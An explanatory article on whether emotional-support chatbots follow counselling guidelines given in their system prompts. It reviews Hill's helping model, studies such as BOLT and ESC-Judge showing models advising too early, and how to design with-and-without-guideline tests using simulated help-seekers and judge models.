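# Do emotional-support chatbots follow the counselling guidelines in their prompts?

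## What does it mean for a chatbot to follow a counselling guideline?

An emotional-support agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that a developer has set up to talk with a person in distress, called the help-seeker. Some companies offer these agents as therapy, others as companions or listeners. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes emotional support as reducing someone's distress and helping them understand and work through the problem behind it, with empathy as one component.

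Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, reviewed 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024 and traced a move in emotional-support systems from models built for one narrow task, such as recognising emotions, to general-purpose language models. A general-purpose model can already write fluently about debt or divorce, but developers often add counselling guidelines to its instructions to give it a method. A fairly direct way to test whether the guidelines change what the model does is to run it with and without them and compare the conversations.

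### Instructions in a prompt

A chatbot's counselling instructions usually go into the system prompt, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines as "the initial instruction set that shapes how Claude behaves throughout a conversation". The developer writes it in ordinary language, and the model receives it before anything the help-seeker types. A guideline prompt is a set of these instructions that lays out a counselling method's stages, skills or rules. It might read: "Ask open questions and reflect the person's feelings before you suggest anything. Offer interpretations tentatively. Let the person choose the plan." The uninstructed agent is the same model without that text.

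*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that system prompts take precedence over users' messages. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that covers the company's rules, the developer's instructions and the user's. So if the prompt forbids early advice and a help-seeker types "skip the questions and tell me what to do", the chatbot should, in principle, follow the prompt.

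Help-seekers rarely see any of this. Most providers keep their prompts confidential and can rewrite them at any time. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI edited the prompt of its Grok chatbot on three dates within one week of July 2025. They also note that developers seldom report any systematic evaluation of how system prompts affect a model's behaviour. A company can therefore say that its chatbot follows a counselling method, even though an outsider with full access to the prompt could confirm only that the prompt contains the method.

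A developer could instead fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on counselling conversations. Unlike a prompt, this changes the model's internal numbers. Anthropic gives several reasons to prefer prompting: it shows results almost at once, whereas fine-tuning can take hours or days; it needs little or no labelled data; a prompt usually still works after the provider updates the model; and a person can read it. Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning* guide also recommends starting with a prompt, although the company's minimum fee for a fine-tuning job is only $4.

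Getting the data can be harder than paying the fee. For *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 104,897 counsellor replies from anonymised real sessions to retrain two Chinese-language models. Retraining raised one model's score for empathic expression from 0.57 to 0.68. Without retraining that model further, the team then added guidance to its prompt, including three examples of counsellors' replies that suited the conversation, and the score rose to 0.79. The two gains were equal, but examples chosen for each conversation give a model more help than a fixed guideline does.

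### Hill's helping model

Several research teams start from the same textbook, which Clara Hill wrote for people learning to counsel. It divides helping into exploration, insight and action. *ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) reduces the book to nine skills, three for each part, to compare agents.

During exploration, the helper hears the person out. The theory comes from Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy, and the techniques are simple: listening attentively, restating what the person said, asking open questions and reflecting feelings. Madani and Srihari look for empathic understanding, encouragement to express emotion, and discussion of the person's thoughts and stories. Suppose an apprentice electrician writes, "Failed the exam again and I still haven't told my dad." An exploring agent might answer, "You've been carrying that on your own. What goes through your mind when you picture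 telling him?" The apprentice replies, "That he'll say he knew it. He paid for the course."

Insight means that the helper and the person find meaning together, and here Hill draws on psychoanalytic and existential thought. The helper may point out a contradiction, offer an interpretation, or talk about what is happening between the two of them. This can go wrong, so the skills Madani and Srihari list include precautions such as building trust first, watching for signs that the person is ready, and offering new perspectives tentatively. Later in the conversation, the agent might say, "I may have this wrong, but your father's verdict sounds harder to face than the exam." The apprentice might answer, "Sort of. I revise as if he's in the room."

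In the action stage, which draws on behavioural and cognitive theory, the helper and the person plan change. Hill covers relaxation, changing a habit, rehearsing a difficult conversation and making a decision. The helper clarifies what the person wants to change, checks that they want to change it now, and weighs options with them. Our apprentice says, "I want to tell him before Sunday. Maybe by text, so he can't interrupt." The agent asks, "What would a text make easier, and what might it leave out?" Suggestions belong in this stage, so language models' tendency to give advice early is a problem.

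The stages are not a fixed script. Even in the older version, a helper could go back to exploring when a plan didn't work, and the sixth edition of *Helping Skills: Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action* (Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith, 2024) replaces the stages with "a more fluid, goal-based model". A chatbot that goes back to exploring has therefore not broken the guideline, and a test that rewarded it for completing the stages in order would measure something Hill did not ask for.

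Much of the computing literature uses a sequence that people easily mistake for Hill's original. Liu and colleagues built ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 written conversations between crowdworkers, some seeking support and others giving it after a short training course. Liu and colleagues kept Hill's exploration and action stages but replaced insight with comforting, which means giving support through empathy and understanding. They considered insight difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers because it usually involves reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings. They also left out Hill's skill of challenging because it usually takes professional experience.

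Five years later, *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrongly attributed "Exploration-Comfort-Action" to Hill. A developer who takes a prompt from this literature and labels it "Hill's model" may therefore be missing the model's middle stage, insight. An agent that followed such a prompt perfectly could still do badly on a test of insight.

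ESConv also shows that a guideline for people can fit a machine poorly. Its supporters labelled each message with one of eight strategies, including questions, reflection of feelings, suggestions and self-disclosure. Self-disclosure accounts for 9.4% of their messages. In the sample line, the supporter admits to not knowing what to say to strangers either, but a language model would have to make up a past to disclose anything similar.

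Two other methods come up often in guideline prompts. Motivational interviewing is a way of drawing out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. According to the clinical article *Motivational Interviewing*, the counsellor begins by exploring, with little planning and no early request to change. The counsellor then guides the client by asking them to imagine life with and without the change, or to rate its importance from 0 to 10. The aim is "change talk", in which the client argues for changing. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured therapy that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. If a client believes that all their colleagues despise them, a CBT therapist might ask them to write the thought down, look for evidence for and against it, and try a small experiment at work before the next session.

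Counselling methods overlap, but a reply that follows one method's guideline can break another's. For example, giving someone a worksheet for testing a gloomy thought is ordinary in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), but it would be a mistake in the first few minutes of motivational interviewing.

### What "follows the guideline" can mean

Suppose a man has spent a year looking after his brother through a bad spell of drinking. He writes, "He's finally moved out. First night I've slept through in months. I feel like a terrible person for saying that." The chatbot, whose prompt includes a guideline to explore before advising, replies, "It sounds as though you're feeling lonely now that he has gone. What has the flat been like without him?"

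The user is relieved, and ashamed of being relieved, but he never said he was lonely. Whether the agent has followed its guideline depends on which of several questions we are asking.

One is whether the agent can state the guideline. Ask it to explain exploration and it would probably give a decent account, with reflection of feelings on the list. That is knowledge, and people show how little it can guarantee. Every supporter in ESConv had passed a course with quiz questions on the stages and strategies, which only 425 of 5,449 applicants managed. Of the 1,342 conversations that were finished and long enough, 289 still missed the quality criteria. (Some of those may have failed because of what the help-seeker wrote, since the criteria covered both sides.)

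Another question is whether the agent behaves differently with the prompt than without it. Suppose the same model without the prompt had answered, "Guilt like this is very common among carers. Here are five things that can help." The two replies have little in common, and if the contrast persists over many conversations, the prompt is affecting the replies. The effect may not be what the developer wanted, since a prompt could also change replies by making them longer or stiffer, or by scattering the word "explore" through them. Conversely, a model that already reflects feelings and asks open questions without the prompt may show no difference while doing everything the guideline prescribes. The comparison shows what the prompt changes, but a separate check is needed to learn whether the replies follow the guideline.

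Adherence is how far the agent does what the guideline prescribes and avoids what it forbids. The lonely-flat reply adheres very well because it reflects a feeling, asks an open question and gives no advice. The uninstructed reply, which gives five tips, meets almost none of the guideline's requirements.

Competence is how skilfully the agent does these things and how well it fits them to this person. The uninstructed agent was more competent because it noticed the man's guilt, whereas the instructed agent gave a well-formed reflection of a feeling he does not have. In this invented case, the prompt raised adherence but lowered competence, and a checklist would have scored the change as an improvement.

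Training for human helpers distinguishes between using a skill and using it well. *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training* describes a course in which psychology students watch two videos for each skill, first of a helper using it poorly, then of one using it well. *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* describes ENACT, a rating scale for counselling by non-specialists that includes quality in the score. For handling feelings, a helper gets a 1 for never asking about emotions or for dismissing them, a 2 for drawing them out without normalising them, and a 3 for drawing them out, exploring them and normalising them. The lonely-flat reply would probably get a 2, which seems about right, but the score would not show that the agent had identified the wrong feeling.

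An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters whether a support strategy fits the conversation. They trained a chatbot on ESConv to choose a strategy and then write a reply that used it. They compared it with a version that picked strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. Both versions asked questions, reassured and made suggestions, but the random one chose when to do each without regard to the conversation. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the first version 56 times and the random one 36 times, and the rest were ties. The first version's lead was clear for helping people identify their problem and for making useful suggestions, but too small to be reliable for comforting, perhaps because reassurance is welcome at almost any point. The models were small by today's standards, but the design tests for fit, which counting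 skills would miss.

Adherence and competence are hard to separate in practice, and scoring instructions often combine them. For exploration, Madani and Srihari ask the scorer to "determine if" the agent invites and validates emotional experiences, which is mostly adherence, and to evaluate "how well" it conveys empathic understanding, which is competence. A win on exploration therefore reflects a mix of the two.

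Reading the agent's words cannot show whether they helped the person. The carer might type, "Not lonely. Relieved, which is worse," and go on to have his most honest conversation in months, or he might close the window. Someone has to ask him whether it helped. ESConv's help-seekers did rate the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. But a drop in the rating was one of the criteria for including a conversation in the dataset, and there was no comparison group of people who had talked to an untrained stranger or to nobody. The averages also do not show whether following a guideline more closely makes such ratings fall further.

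## How do models counsel without a guideline, and can a short instruction change that?

A guideline prompt can improve a model's counselling only where the model wasn't already doing what the guideline asks, so it helps to know how models counsel without one. Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) described this in detail in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, then tried to correct three habits with one-sentence instructions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. These models are now obsolete and the numbers are out of date, but the way some of the instructions failed is still informative.

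### The BOLT study

Chiu and colleagues used their BOLT framework to compare models with 259 motivational interviewing conversations from public videos, which earlier researchers had rated as high quality (155) or low quality (104). They based the models' prompt on ones that people were sharing on Reddit. The basic version told the model to act as a professional therapist and provide evidence-based therapy, but it named no skills to use or avoid.

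The models worked in two settings. In one, a model wrote the next reply at each point in a real session. In the other, it talked for up to 20 turns with GPT-4, which played a client based on one of the transcripts.

The team then looked for 13 behaviours in each reply. Six are reflections, in which the therapist restates the client's needs, emotions, values, strengths or inner conflicts, or the consequences of what they do. Three are open questions, about experiences, perspectives and emotions. Two, problem-solving and planning, count as solutions. The last two are normalising, which here includes sympathy and reassurance, and psychoeducation, or teaching the client about symptoms or treatment. A reply can contain several behaviours.

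A language model assigned the labels using definitions and a few examples. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 283 therapist utterances by hand. The model scored 57.7% on macro-F1, compared with 14.1% for random labelling. F1 combines the share of labels that were right with the share of real instances the labeller found, and "macro" means that each behaviour counts equally in the average. The labelling is therefore fairly error-prone. The same model labelled the human transcripts, so some of its errors should cancel out in the comparison, but a gap of three or four points deserves little weight.

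The gap in problem-solving was much bigger than that. All four models used problem-solving more often than the average human therapist, by 31.9 percentage points for GPT-4, 23.1 for GPT-3.5, 19.9 for Llama2-70b and 8.5 for Llama2-13b. Poor human sessions also contain more problem-solving than good ones, but all four models exceeded even the poor sessions, and GPT-4 did so by 27.3 points.

Most of the models also asked too few questions. GPT-4 asked about experiences 14.2 points less often than the average therapist and about emotions 9.5 points less often, and GPT-3.5 was similar. The Llama models fell short by only about three points, one in asking about experiences and the other in asking about emotions. Longer replies alone would not explain why the models gave more advice and asked fewer questions, because a longer reply has more room for both.

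The models did better at reflecting. All four reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist, by 3.4 to 7.9 points, as good therapists also do. They reflected needs and strengths even more often than the good therapists did, which may be too much. A reply in this style might acknowledge the feeling and then move quickly to offering help, as in this invented example: "It sounds exhausting, and it says a lot about you that you're still trying. Here are some things that could help."

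The models' timing was mixed. GPT-4 first turned to planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average therapist and Llama2-70b 3.2 turns earlier, but both began problem-solving less than one turn early. Three of the four models started normalising one to two turns late. More tellingly, GPT-4 offered problem-solving 18.1 points more often than the average therapist did after a client shared a negative emotion. Good human therapists tend to reflect the emotion then, and do so 15.9 points more often than poor ones.

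Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often resemble low-quality therapists, but their results are more mixed. Across frequency, timing and reactions to the client, GPT-4 was closer to good therapy in 33.7% of comparisons and closer to poor therapy in 32.1%, with the rest unclear. Llama2-70b did better, at 38.4% for good therapy and 24.8% for poor. The conclusion fits the two GPT models' habits of giving advice and not asking questions, but it is too broad to describe everything the team measured.

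### Three short instructions

The team next added one instruction at a time to the therapist prompt. The first told the model to "focus more on asking questions to allow client to express their experiences", the second to focus less on offering solutions, and the third to focus less on normalising, sympathy and reassurance. Although the models were late with normalising, the third instruction fits the dataset, in which good therapists normalised less often than poor ones. The table gives the share of replies that showed the targeted behaviour before and after each instruction was added.

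| Model | Ask more about experiences | Offer fewer solutions | Normalise less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.9% → 57.0% | 47.6% → 26.5% | 21.9% → 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% → 43.9% | 40.1% → 39.2% | 21.9% → 20.5% |
| Llama2-70b | 48.0% → 46.5% | 34.3% → 20.2% | 9.6% → 4.5% |
| Llama2-13b | 40.1% → 32.3% | 28.0% → 12.4% | 13.7% → 4.7% |

Only GPT-4 moved the right way by a useful amount every time. GPT-3.5 asked more questions when told to but went on advising and reassuring almost as before. The Llama models cut back on both solutions and normalising, yet neither asked more questions, and Llama2-13b asked fewer. (Llama2-70b had less need to, since it already asked about experiences in nearly half its replies.)

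Asking a model to do more of something is a different test from asking it to do less. A model can follow "ask more questions" by adding a question to the end of the reply it would have written anyway. The labeller allows several behaviours per reply, so the question counts even if the reply still contains five tips. To follow "offer fewer solutions", the model has to leave out what it would normally build the reply around and write something else. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 responded more than Llama2-70b to the instruction about questions but less to the one about solutions, so testing only one instruction would have given a misleading picture of which model is easier to steer.

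A guideline for exploration requires an agent both to draw the person out and to hold back advice. A test that counts only the prescribed skills would not detect an agent that adds them while still doing everything the guideline forbids.

Even GPT-4 still differed from human therapists when given the instruction. The baseline gaps imply that the average therapist asked about experiences in roughly 44% of replies and offered problem-solving in somewhere between 14% and 20%. GPT-4 went from asking about experiences less often than therapists to asking more often, and its 26.5% rate of problem-solving was still above the level of the poor human sessions. These estimates are rough, and the method fails for normalising, where GPT-4's starting rate of 21.9% is smaller than the 24.9 points by which it supposedly exceeded human therapists, so the two figures can't describe the same set of replies.

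The instructions raised GPT-4's adherence, but we also don't know whether the extra questions were any good. Chiu and colleagues measured what the models did and when, and they said plainly that they did not assess how skilfully the models did it.

### More reassurance than advice

These models may have tended more towards reassurance than advice. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, took 4,833 moments from ESConv, the crowdworkers' support conversations, and had models choose one of its eight strategies before writing each reply. GPT-4 chose affirmation and reassurance 60.0% of the time, against 17.9% for the human supporters, and chose to ask a question 1.4% of the time, against 16.6%. It made suggestions slightly more often than the humans did, 20.7% against 16.1%, while GPT-3.5 made them less than half as often as the humans.

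The two teams counted strategies differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict BOLT's. Kang and colleagues' models had to name a single strategy per reply, so a reply that comforts someone and then lists tips could be recorded as comfort alone. BOLT would record both. In both studies, the GPT models of the time reassured people a great deal and asked them too few questions.

GPT-4 picked the same strategy as the human supporter in 22.1% of cases, compared with 12.6% expected from random choice. The low match does not by itself show poor counselling, since the supporters were briefly trained crowdworkers and more than one strategy can suit a given moment. But most of the models did worst in the exploration stage, when a supporter should be asking questions. They did better at comforting and action, which may be one reason why guideline prompts add less in the action stage.

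Kang and colleagues also found that a vague request for more support can make replies worse. When they had GPT-3.5 revise its own replies to be more emotionally supportive, its bias towards favourite strategies rose from 1.38 to 1.60 (0 means no favourites), and the share of replies that human raters scored as failures rose from 16.7% to 21.2%. The raters judged only about 100 dialogues, so the rise in failures amounts to a few replies. When a small model fine-tuned on ESConv chose a specific strategy for GPT-3.5 to use in each reply, the bias fell to 0.36 and the failures to 8.0%.

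### Do newer models still advise early?

*SweetieChat* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) summarised the style as "empathy + suggestions". *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) again found that GPT-4 did a lot of problem-solving and asked few open questions, though a customised prompt narrowed the gap with human therapists.

Models released since then vary a good deal in how they counsel. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, each in conversations with seven simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia. A judge model counted how often each model turned to solving problems before exploring the situation. Mistral Medium did so 4.29 times per conversation, GPT-4.1 once, and the other two 0.71 times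 each.

All four models share this failing, as Fonseca and colleagues stress, but it is much milder in a model that jumps ahead less than once per conversation than in one that does so four times. The judge also found no instance of a model rushing past an emotion in any of the 28 conversations.

Length was a more consistent problem across models. They wrote 1.8 to 3.3 words for every word from the caregiver, and their average reply length ranged from 276 to 587 words. Even 276 words is about a page of a paperback, which is a lot to read for someone who has just had terrible news.

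At least one model no longer asks too few questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked nearly four questions for every reflection, while GPT-4.1 reflected more often than it asked questions. Mistral Medium seems to have asked no questions in five of its seven conversations. With so few conversations and a single judge model, these figures are useful for little beyond spotting large differences.

Smaller open models still give a lot of advice. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split 472 Reddit posts into fragments and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, to simulate a person telling their story gradually. The model gave advice in 58.9% of its 3,170 replies and showed empathy in 32.1%. At most 472 of those replies, one per post, came after the last fragment, so at least 74% of the advice came before the model had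 received the whole post.

The design is a little unfair to the model. The fragments were fixed in advance, so if the model asked a question, the next message didn't answer it. Some of the posters also wanted advice. Still, the advice labels matched those of two human coders reasonably well, and better than the validation labels did.

None of this covers the newest models, but Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a very short prompt still changes a recent one in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts once with no prompt, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The therapist prompt was little more than "You are a licensed therapist to the client who wrote the following message". Two judge models scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing (agreeing with the person's account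 of who or what was to blame).

Prompting the model to act as a therapist or a friend made its replies more soothing. The therapist prompt also increased reframing and reduced endorsement, while the friend prompt had the opposite effect on both. A sentence or two of instruction is therefore enough to change how a recent model responds.

But a model that replies more like a therapist is not necessarily following a counselling guideline more closely. Chi and colleagues looked only at the first reply to each post. In Hill's model, offering a new perspective belongs to the insight stage, which usually comes later, so a therapist prompt that produces more reframing in the first reply may move the model away from exploration. Chi and colleagues did not score advice, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.6 gives it too early or whether the therapist role affects this. Testing whether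 a model can keep to a method requires a prompt that states the method, which usually means a longer prompt.

### Why would a model advise too soon?

Chiu and colleagues suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. These raters usually judge the next reply on its own. A reply with five practical tips looks more helpful than one that asks "What was that like?", even if the question would lead to a better conversation. Raters also can't see the changes therapy aims at, which may take several sessions to appear.

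This is a conjecture. The researchers called it "likely" and "plausible", and BOLT has no test of it.

*HEART* (2026), which compares human and model replies to the same 300 support dialogues, offers some indirect evidence. Human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of cases and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Yet the models' replies tended to follow a template and varied less in tone than the humans' replies. If people who judge one message at a time like the template, training on their judgements would reinforce it. But the raters may have been responding to warmth or fluency, so the result doesn't show that they like early advice.

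Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, place the cause earlier, in what a model learns from its initial training on text. They argue that a model leans on the strategies it knows well and handles the others poorly. A retraining method based on this idea improved the choice of strategy in two small models, but it could have worked for another reason. Both models had also already gone through the later rounds of training, so the experiment could not show whether the cause lay in the initial training or in those later rounds.

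Kang and colleagues' data include a relevant comparison, though it was not designed to answer this question. They used the base version of Llama2-70B, which had no training on human preferences. It chose to ask questions 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the human supporters, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. That fits the suspicion about preference training. However, the base model had two worked examples in its prompt and the GPT models had none, and Kang and colleagues found that examples alone reduce a model's favouritism. The base model also chose reassurance 32.0% of the time, nearly twice the human rate, so at least some of that habit was present before preference training.

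BOLT also contains a counterexample. The Llama2-70b that Chiu and colleagues tested had preference training, yet it asked about experiences in 48.0% of its replies, more than the average human therapist. Preference training therefore doesn't have to stop a model from asking questions, and what the raters reward may matter more than whether the model is trained on their ratings. To settle this, someone would have to test one model on the same support conversations before and after its preference training.

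## How is a test with and without the guideline built?

ESC-Judge, Madani and Srihari's framework based on Hill's counselling model, can compare any two emotional-support agents. In their experiment, they ran three models with and without a prompt stating Hill's method. Each agent talked with simulated help-seekers, which are language models playing people with a described problem, history and temperament. A judge model, also a language model, then read two conversations side by side and picked the better one on each of Hill's skills.

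Simulated help-seekers are useful because a real person can't have the same conversation twice. Someone who has just told one chatbot about a divorce comes to the next one calmer, or tired of the subject. A simulated help-seeker starts fresh each time, so a difficult one is about equally difficult for both chatbots. However, it may not behave like a real person in distress.

### Writing the role cards

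Each simulated help-seeker follows a role card, a written description of the character. ESC-Judge builds the card in steps, drawing some parts at random and having GPT-4o write others.

The program first draws one of six categories, such as financial stress or health, and then one of the problems listed under it. There are about 50 problems, from eviction to finishing a PhD. GPT-4o then invents an age, a family situation and an occupation to fit. A language model asked simply to "invent a person" tends to produce the same few people, so the prompt tells GPT-4o to list five family situations and ten occupations and use the ones at randomly drawn positions. To create life events, GPT-4o similarly lists 20 kinds of event, takes one by number, writes 25 scenarios of that kind and takes one of those.

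The last part of each card describes behaviour. Madani and Srihari drew on Hill's textbook for 13 traits that shape how a helping conversation goes. Five are the "Big Five" personality traits, each reduced to two options, such as introverted or extroverted. The others include habits of thought (expecting the worst, for example), past experience of therapy, support from family and friends, and ways of coping. The options allow 373,248 combinations of traits, not counting the problem or life history, and the experiment used 25 cards.

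In a final step, GPT-4o checks the card for contradictions and writes it up. Madani and Srihari's sample card describes a non-binary marketing specialist, aged 27, who was bullied at school, went through their parents' divorce, and distrusts therapists after a bad experience. The card also describes them as outgoing and openly expressive, then a few lines later as emotionally shut down, so the check isn't very strict.

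GPT-4o plays every help-seeker. Its instructions add little to the card. They tell the model that it is talking to an emotional-support expert and should focus on its problem and stay consistent with its traits.

### The two versions of each agent

The agents were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small models that are now well behind the best. Each ran with and without the Hill prompt, making six versions.

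The Hill prompt is about 250 words long. It casts the model as a supportive counsellor who uses Hill's approach and gives it four or five instructions for each stage:

- **Exploration:** greet the person warmly, invite them to talk in detail, listen with open questions and reflections, validate their feelings, and clarify their experience before going on.
- **Insight:** move gently to deeper reflection, help the person see patterns, offer observations tentatively, and support them in finding meaning.
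- **Action:** discuss strategies together, encourage realistic goals and steps, offer coping tools where they fit, and end with a summary and some confidence in the person.

A closing list deals with style. The agent should use empathic language, check its understanding, keep professional boundaries and "stay conversational".

Parts of the prompt describe Hill's method awkwardly. It calls for "moving systematically through three stages", although Hill lets a helper go back. It also includes an instruction to deliver responses "addressing Exploration, Insight, and Action", which a model could interpret as covering all three in every message. The prompt doesn't plainly forbid early advice, so the model has to infer that rule from the order of the stages and the words "before proceeding".

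Madani and Srihari print the Hill prompt in full but not the prompt, if any, that the uninstructed agents received, though they say they have released all their prompts with the code. The uninstructed agents might have had an empty system prompt, a line such as "You are a helpful assistant", or a line telling them to give emotional support. This matters because, as we have already seen, GPT-5.6 replied differently when a single sentence cast it as a therapist. If the uninstructed agents had no such sentence, some of the Hill prompt's effect may come from its opening words, "You are a supportive counselor", rather than from its stages.

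The best baseline for testing a guideline is probably a minimal prompt that tells the model what its job is, because a developer who dropped the guideline would still do that. *TherapyGym* (2026), which evaluates therapy chatbots, uses this as its whole therapist prompt: "You are a professional CBT therapist providing help online. Be colloquial and concise." *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models as therapists in simulated sessions, gives general-purpose models a minimal prompt "to avoid unfair knowledge injection".

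### Running the conversations

In every conversation that Madani and Srihari print, the supporter opens with "Hey! how's it going?" The agent and the help-seeker then take turns. Every agent has the same settings. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, is set to 0.7, and no message can exceed 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

When two language models talk to each other, they keep exchanging thanks and goodbyes after they have finished discussing the problem. Madani and Srihari therefore limit every conversation to 20 turns, and they trained a small classifier to detect farewells and end the conversation sooner. The classifier let 99% of the exchanges that were not endings continue, but it missed about 30% of the real endings, so some transcripts still finish with pleasantries.

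The same card produces different words in different conversations. Two of the printed conversations use the same role, a father who feels caught between his family's culture and the society around him. In one he answers the greeting by saying he is "doing alright", while in the other he is "doing okay" but adds that life has been a rollercoaster. The agents had written only the same greeting at that point, so the difference arose by chance. Because each message responds to the one before, small differences can grow, and one agent may talk to a more forthcoming version of the father than the other does.

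### How the judge decides

Madani and Srihari turned Hill's textbook into a scoring guide by having GPT-4o read the chapters on each stage and propose skills to score. They merged duplicates, sent vague items back for rewriting and tested the result on 50 pairs of conversations. If human raters agreed too little on an item (a kappa below 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), the team reworded or dropped it, which left nine items.

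| Stage | Skill | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding | Grasps and reflects the person's inner world |
| Exploration | Encouragement of emotional expression | Invites difficult feelings and validates them |
| Exploration | Exploration of thoughts and narratives | Draws out beliefs and stories with open questions and restatements |
| Insight | Establish a trusting foundation | Builds safety before interpreting |
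| Insight | Assess readiness for insight | Notices cues such as confusion and doesn't push |
| Insight | Use gentle challenges and interpretations | Offers new perspectives tentatively |
| Action | Clarify the desired change | Settles on a specific goal before planning |
| Action | Ensure readiness and collaboration | Checks motivation and plans together |
| Action | Brainstorm and evaluate options | Generates several ideas and weighs them |

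The judge is o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. For each skill, it receives the definition and both complete transcripts, explains its reasoning, and gives a verdict of A, B or tie. An exploration score therefore covers exploring skills used anywhere in the conversation, not just at the start.

Language models that compare two texts often favour the one in a particular position, such as the first. ESC-Judge therefore runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the transcripts. If the two verdicts differ, the comparison counts as a tie. Each pair of transcripts gets 18 judgements, two for each of nine skills, for a total of 6,750 across the experiment. When the judge's output doesn't fit the required format, ESC-Judge skips that instance.

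Swapping the order of the transcripts works well against a judge that always picks the first one, because its two verdicts would disagree and the comparison would count as a tie. It is less effective against a judge that guesses. If the judge picked A or B at random with equal probability, its two verdicts would agree in about half of the comparisons, and ESC-Judge would record those as wins. The wins would split roughly evenly between the two sides over many comparisons, but not necessarily over 25.

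The rubric's wording also overlaps with the Hill prompt. Both come from the same book, and both mention open-ended questions, validating feelings, offering perspectives tentatively and brainstorming. The instructed agent's prompt therefore contains, in effect, part of the marking scheme. This is fair enough for a test of adherence, but the rubric would be a poor way to find out whether Hill's method is better than other ways of supporting people, because it gives no credit for useful support that Hill doesn't prescribe.

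### From verdicts to a winner

For each skill, agent A gets 1 point if the judge prefers it, 0 if the judge prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie. A's stage score for one role is the average over the three skills in that stage:

S(r) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

Here r is the role and each w is the result for one skill. If A is the instructed agent and the judge's verdicts on exploration are A, A and tie, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. With another help-seeker, the verdicts might be B, tie and B, which gives (0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.17.

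The result for the stage is the average of these scores over all the roles:

S̄ = (S(r₁) + S(r₂) + … + S(r₂₅)) / 25

With only the two roles above, the average would be exactly 0.5, a tie. A wins the stage if the average is above 0.5, and B wins if it is below.

This rule makes no allowance for chance. Each stage has 75 results, one for each of three skills in each of 25 roles. If 74 were ties and A won the other, the average would be 0.507 and A would win the stage. An average of 0.95 would also count as a win, so we can learn very little from a win alone about how much a guideline helped.

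With only 25 roles, an agent can easily win a stage by luck. Suppose, for simplicity, that each role produces a clear winner and the instructed agent wins 13 of the 25. Its average is 0.52, so it wins the stage. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying win rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 34% to 70%. If the guideline had no effect, the instructed agent would still win 13 or more roles half of the time. It would have to win at least 18 for the interval to exclude 50%.

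Stage scores usually fall between 0 and 1, which narrows the interval somewhat. With a standard deviation of 0.35 across roles, the standard error of the average would be 0.35 / √25 = 0.07, and the interval would extend about 0.14 on either side. An average of 0.60 would still be compatible with no effect.

I used the Wilson interval for the 13 wins, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests.

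The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, the "CLT" of the title, which holds only for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 data points, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With smaller samples, the formula can give absurd results. If an agent won all 25 roles, it would give an interval of zero width, as if no other outcome were possible, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 87% to 100%.

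Agreement across models would be stronger evidence than any single small improvement. Even if the guideline had no effect, all three models would score higher with it on a given stage about one time in eight. Agreement across the three stages adds less evidence than it seems to, because the judge scores them from the same transcripts, and an agent that makes a good impression early may score higher in all of them.

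### Which comparisons isolate the prompt?

The six agents form 15 pairings, each with 25 roles, which gives the experiment 375 pairs of transcripts. Most of these pairs compare something other than the prompt.

| What differs between the two agents | Pairings | Pairs of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 3 | 75 |
| Only the model | 6 | 150 |
| Both the prompt and the model | 6 | 150 |

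One test compares Llama-3.1-8B with and without the Hill prompt. The two versions share the same training, settings, 25 role cards, help-seeker model and judge. Apart from chance, only the prompt can explain a difference between them. The help-seeker's messages will also differ, because a person asked "What was that like?" answers differently from one given five tips. The prompt causes that difference, so it counts as part of the prompt's effect.

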